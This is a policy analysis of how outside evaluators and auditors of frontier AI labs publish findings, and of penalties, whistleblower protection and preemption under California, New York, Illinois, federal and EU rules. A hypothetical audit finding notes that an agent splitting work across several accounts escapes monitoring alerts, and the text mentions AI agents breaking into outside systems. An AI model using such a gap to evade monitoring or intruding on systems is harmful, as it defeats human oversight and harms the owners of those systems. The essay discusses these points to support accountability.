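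Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

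Reuters also saw a contract, but Stan and Radar Digital disagree about whether its terms let evaluators publish confidential details without a company's consent.

The people who described the talks were anonymous, and a company may ask for more control than it gets. But Anthropic itself confirmed that it can withhold approval from new evaluators. These firms probably have the least bargaining power because they have no record with the company and may hope for more work.

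Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced more open terms for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) describes the arrangement in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The team has six researchers, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

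These terms are voluntary, and an evaluator that loses its access has little use for a right to publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected a month earlier that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Banking is also a poor model for publication, because US rules keep examiners' reports confidential.

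### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's central estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

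METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

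For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. The study therefore does not show how much METR could publish under those categories.

METR was free to disagree with Anthropic's August risk report, and did so in a companion review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

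The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That wording would hardly have helped a competitor, but readers would have known that the speedup was close to a factor of two and might have exceeded it. A company with a right of approval could have blocked publication of this disagreement.

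A company can also avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company had asked METR to comment on. The report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarised them. METR did not review whether omitting the underlying evidence was appropriate. A rule that requires evaluators to comment on redactions should therefore cover omitted evidence too.

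Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public needs the evidence as well as the evaluators' judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and they cannot develop one if each assessment rests on material that only a few people have seen.

Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is partly about safety, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger. This is a good reason to withhold a research method that others could copy. It is a weaker reason to withhold measurements of the method's effects, though rivals could still learn from them which approaches are worth trying.

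### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

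The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

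The public accounts do not establish what the researchers told METR or which policy they allegedly broke, so outsiders cannot tell whose version is right. Even if OpenAI's version is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and a finding can be lost before anyone drafts it. Written rules on what staff may tell a named evaluator would reduce this risk. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, but this does not define the limits of what they may share.

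### Secrecy in government reviews

Officials can also keep findings from the public. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the centre was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

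The same order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, under which the government could get access to them up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the White House planned to show the finished framework only to participating companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the administration in early September to publish it.

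The order also classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Secrecy makes sense here, because attackers could learn from the tests what to try, and developers could train models to pass them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the framework's general rules, such as which models qualify for review. If a developer promised in its own framework to follow the federal process, an auditor in Illinois would have to check that promise, possibly without being allowed to read the process.

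Sending audit findings straight to the government, as the FRONTIER Act would, stops a company from hiding them from officials but does not ensure that the public learns of them.

### One finding under four publication rules

Suppose an auditor's draft contains this finding:

> The company promises to review every serious alert within 24 hours. In a sample of 400 alerts, staff missed the deadline for 188. The delays began in March, when managers moved half the reviewers to an unannounced product, Model X. An agent that divides its work among several accounts triggers no alert.

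The second sentence is embarrassing, the third reveals a commercial plan, and the fourth could help someone evade the monitoring.

| Publication rule | What the public would probably read |
|---|---|
| The company must approve the report | Nothing, or "The auditor recommended faster review of alerts" |
| The company has a fixed period to comment, then the auditor decides | The first two sentences, the March staffing change without the product's name, a general warning about a gap in monitoring, and the company's reply |
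| The company may redact on listed grounds | "Staff missed the deadline for 188. The delays began in March, when managers moved half the reviewers to [trade secret]. [Cybersecurity]" |
| The same, with an outside referee for disputes | As above, but with any unjustified redaction restored |

If the company must approve what is published, the auditor has a reason to accept bland wording, since the finding may otherwise not be published at all. OpenAI's published contract extracts require this approval, and Anthropic takes the same approach with new evaluators.

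A **fixed comment period** lets the company correct mistakes. If 20 of the 188 late alerts turned out to be duplicates, the auditor could recalculate the figures before publication. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, normally gives them up to 30 days to comment on a draft and prints their written comments with its report. An AI company's auditor might, however, publish a trade secret or a security risk without recognising it.

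**Redaction on listed grounds** protects those secrets, but a company can interpret the grounds too broadly. In Illinois, this developer might redact the number 188, arguing that it could help attackers to know that nearly half of serious alerts wait too long. The public and the state would then read that staff had missed the deadline for "[cybersecurity]" of the 400 alerts. Under Anthropic's October terms, METR could publicly call such a redaction unjustified, but it could not restore the number.

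An outside referee could read the full finding and restore redacted text. US judges already do something similar in public records cases, where they can privately examine documents that an agency has withheld. The closest equivalent for AI is the Under Secretary's power to review redactions under the July FRONTIER Act. In this example, a referee would probably restore the number, because it describes the company's own performance and does not explain how to evade the monitoring. The sentence about dividing work among accounts should stay secret until the company fixes the flaw.

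Using a referee adds delay and lets one more person learn the secret. A short deadline would limit the delay, and the auditor could publish everything not in dispute while the referee decided. The company would then have little to gain from contesting one number just to delay the whole report.

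## Enforcing the duties

An auditor can publish a damaging report, but only a government body can penalise the company for what the report describes. In California, New York and Illinois, the state Attorney General has to sue the company for a civil penalty, which is paid to the state. The agencies that receive incident reports cannot impose these penalties themselves, and neither can people harmed by a model.

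### Who can act

| Failure | California (in force) | Illinois (from 2027; audits from 2028) | July FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late incident report | Attorney General can seek a penalty | Same | US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general can seek a penalty | Commission can fine |
| False statement | Same | Same | Bill's summary mentions only misstatements in reports and opinions under the IVO rules | Commission can fine for wrong answers to its formal requests |
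| Refused audit | No audit duty | Same | Same as for a missing report | Commission can fine for refusing access to a model |
| Adverse finding | No audit duty | No penalty for the finding itself, but the Attorney General can sue over the breach behind it | Same, and the Secretary of Commerce can restrict the model if the risk is imminent | Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

New York's Attorney General has much the same role as California's. In all three states, the penalties apply only to large developers.

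The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before final passage, penalises a developer that "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit" as the act requires. A company that hired no auditor would clearly be liable. If a company hired an auditor but withheld the test records, the Attorney General would have to argue that the audit did not meet the act's requirements.

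The penalty clauses do not expressly let a court order a company to file a missing report, rerun a test or give an auditor access. But California and Illinois leave remedies under other laws in place, so a state might be able to seek such an order under those laws.

### What a late report could cost

California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the text of the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois.

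The July FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue reports an incident 60 days late. This is its first violation, the incident is reportable under every regime, and all the laws apply, including the federal bill.

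| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| New York | $1 million ($3 million for a later violation) | 0.01% (0.03%) | 53 minutes (2.6 hours) |
| Illinois | $1 million ($3 million for a later violation) | 0.01% (0.03%) | 53 minutes (2.6 hours) |
| July FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $60 million | 0.6% | 2.2 days |
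| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the fine, but the EU maximum does not rise with each day of delay. A company could dispute how late its report was, because the Act only requires a report "without undue delay" and the exact deadlines are in the voluntary Code of Practice.

If a company cared only about money, a penalty would deter it from reporting late when:

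q × F > G

A penalty deters the company from delaying a report if qF is greater than G, where q is the chance that the authorities discover the violation and win the case, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by waiting. If a delay let the company sign a $20 million contract that the news would have ruined, California's penalty would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Neither would the three states' first-violation penalties, which total $3 million. The July FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty would deter it if q were above one in three, and the EU's would if q were above about 7%.

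These are maximums, and courts and the Commission can set much lower amounts. A company that reports late may also, for example, make a false statement and break its own framework. Those three violations could cost it up to $3 million in California. In New York or Illinois they could cost up to $7 million if a court counted the second and third as later violations. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which a developer that sells to banks and hospitals may fear more than the penalty.

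State lawmakers had considered higher figures. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An earlier version of New York's act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), also allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Even a $10 million penalty would be only 0.1% of this company's revenue.

A fixed maximum is a heavier burden for smaller companies. The July FRONTIER Act would also cover a frontier developer with $60 million in revenue, and the same 60-day delay could cost that developer a full year's revenue. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, avoids this problem for large companies, but the €15 million alternative can still be severe for a small one.

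The Illinois penalty for skipping an audit is also low compared with the audit's cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, so a company that skipped its first one would risk a penalty about equal to what it saved. Penalties for skipping three in a row could reach $7 million, which gives the company a stronger reason to comply after the first year.

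### When a government can restrict a model

An adverse audit finding does not by itself take a model off the market. In Illinois, a company could publish an audit report that found it had not substantially complied and keep selling the model while the Attorney General sued. The state laws do not let officials suspend a model because it is dangerous. Illinois does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day.

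Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can go further and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can face the 3% fine.

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes provisional and final orders. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger was too urgent, the order could take effect without notice. It would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding.

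If an IVO concluded on 1 March that a model posed such a risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March. A provisional order issued by the Secretary on 5 March would expire on 19 April. A final order issued on 19 April would last until 18 July, and the company could then resume unless the Secretary made a new finding.

Each order would have to state its basis, what it restricted and what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington, DC. Congress would receive every order. These limits would make it harder for an official to block a disfavoured company's model indefinitely, but if a model remained dangerous, the Secretary would also have to justify restricting it again every 90 days.

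A company that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. For the company in the example, a single violation lasting 60 days would cost up to $600 million, or 6% of its revenue.

Under the "imminent" standard, many bad findings would not be grounds for suspending a model. In the earlier example of a developer that tested its model for biological weapons risks only with the filters on, an IVO would probably report a material weakness. But to suspend the model, the Secretary would need evidence of a present or impending risk of catastrophe, and an inadequate test might not provide it.

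The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Currently, the administration can influence a release informally. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. It is unclear from the bill's summary whether such a request would count as a restriction if the company agrees to it.

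The three current federal bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act's approval system, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would not have to prove an emergency first.

### How hidden failures come to light

Authorities can penalise only violations they learn about, and employees are often the first to know. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true and must submit it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

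California employees outside the safety team can rely on a general whistleblower law if they report a breach of the law to the government, as METR explains. But they have weaker protection if they report a serious danger that breaks no law. The legislature also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules.

If a covered employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A judge can also grant temporary relief during the case, and an appeal does not suspend it.

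Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and inform directors at least quarterly, except for any director accused in the report. The channel is useful when middle managers are hiding a problem, but less useful when the directors already know and prefer not to act.

SB 53 does not list outside auditors or evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which concerned communications with METR, shows why this could matter. Illinois will offer broader protection in 2027. METR notes that the state's general whistleblower law will protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI act without specifying a recipient, so it may cover disclosures to the press. It could then cover disclosures to an auditor too.

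In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive protects people whose employment contracts are governed by EU law, and the AI Office takes reports through an online tool. In the United States, Trahan's office said the June draft would create federal whistleblower standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill's summary doesn't mention any.

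Investigators can also find violations by comparing documents. A company might tell the AI Office that its agents broke into two outside systems, but tell California about only one. A victim's account can expose a missing report too. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its breach before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. But these comparisons depend on authorities sharing the reports they receive, and California's act does not list foreign regulators among the bodies to which officials may pass incident reports. Officials in California and at the AI Office could hold contradictory accounts without knowing it.

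Auditors' work can also lead to enforcement. An IVO's urgent referral could prompt an emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act, and the Illinois Attorney General could start an investigation based on a finding in a redacted audit report.

Someone injured by a model may still be able to sue under ordinary law, such as for negligence, and obtain the developer's internal records through the court. New York's act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. But lawsuits usually begin after the harm, and a settlement can keep the records secret.

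### The enforcement record so far

There is little public evidence of how the authorities will use these powers. Six months after SB 53 took effect, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explained the law's penalties but mentioned no case in which the Attorney General had sought one. METR's summary of the laws, updated on 28 July, mentions none either.

California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, so in its view there was no missing report to penalise. The Attorney General, who alone can sue, could in principle interpret the act differently.

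The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so any case would be at most four months old by early December. An investigation could also be under way without the public knowing. OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows that at least one developer has filed an incident report with the Commission, but not that the Commission found a breach.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports received from covered employees. The summary could be the first indication of whether employees are using the new protections, but a low number of reports could mean either that employees saw few problems or that they were afraid to report them.

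### The cost of overlapping rules

Once all the enacted laws apply, one incident can require reports to five authorities, though much of the work behind these reports is the same. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois. It expects no significant new spending until the audit duty begins in 2028, but gives no dollar figure.

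Estimates by Brundage and colleagues provide a rough guide to the cost of audits. A $1 million audit would cost the company in the example 0.01% of its revenue. The July FRONTIER Act could also require an audit of a developer with $60 million in revenue, for which the same audit would cost 1.7% of revenue. Staff time, computing power for tests and legal advice would add to both figures. Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering its act, but the statute does not set the amount.

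In California and Illinois, a developer could avoid some duplicate work by following a designated federal rule. But breaking that rule would also violate the state act, so the state could still seek a penalty.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. The June draft of the federal legislation would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards.

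The July FRONTIER Act covered a narrower range of state laws, barring only new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary lists all three state acts as examples of the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

The bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Frontier models cross state borders, and a developer cannot easily train a different one for each state. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future called the July version "a serious step forward".

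The differences among the three current laws are a fairly weak argument for preemption, because the laws share most of their definitions and duties. The argument would be stronger if many more states adopted conflicting technical standards.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. He argued that states had acted while Congress stalled. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for a strong federal minimum that left states free to go further.

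The July bill would have let a participating state's Attorney General seek up to $60 million for the late report in the example, 60 times California's current maximum for one violation. In exchange, the state could not have added reporting duties to cover new dangers.

The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so the Illinois audit duty would remain in force even if a federal law required less. Developers would, however, have to follow both sets of rules where they differed.

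Even if Congress does nothing, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A federal agency whose contract required a developer to keep an incident secret could therefore prevent California from enforcing the act's reporting duty for that incident.
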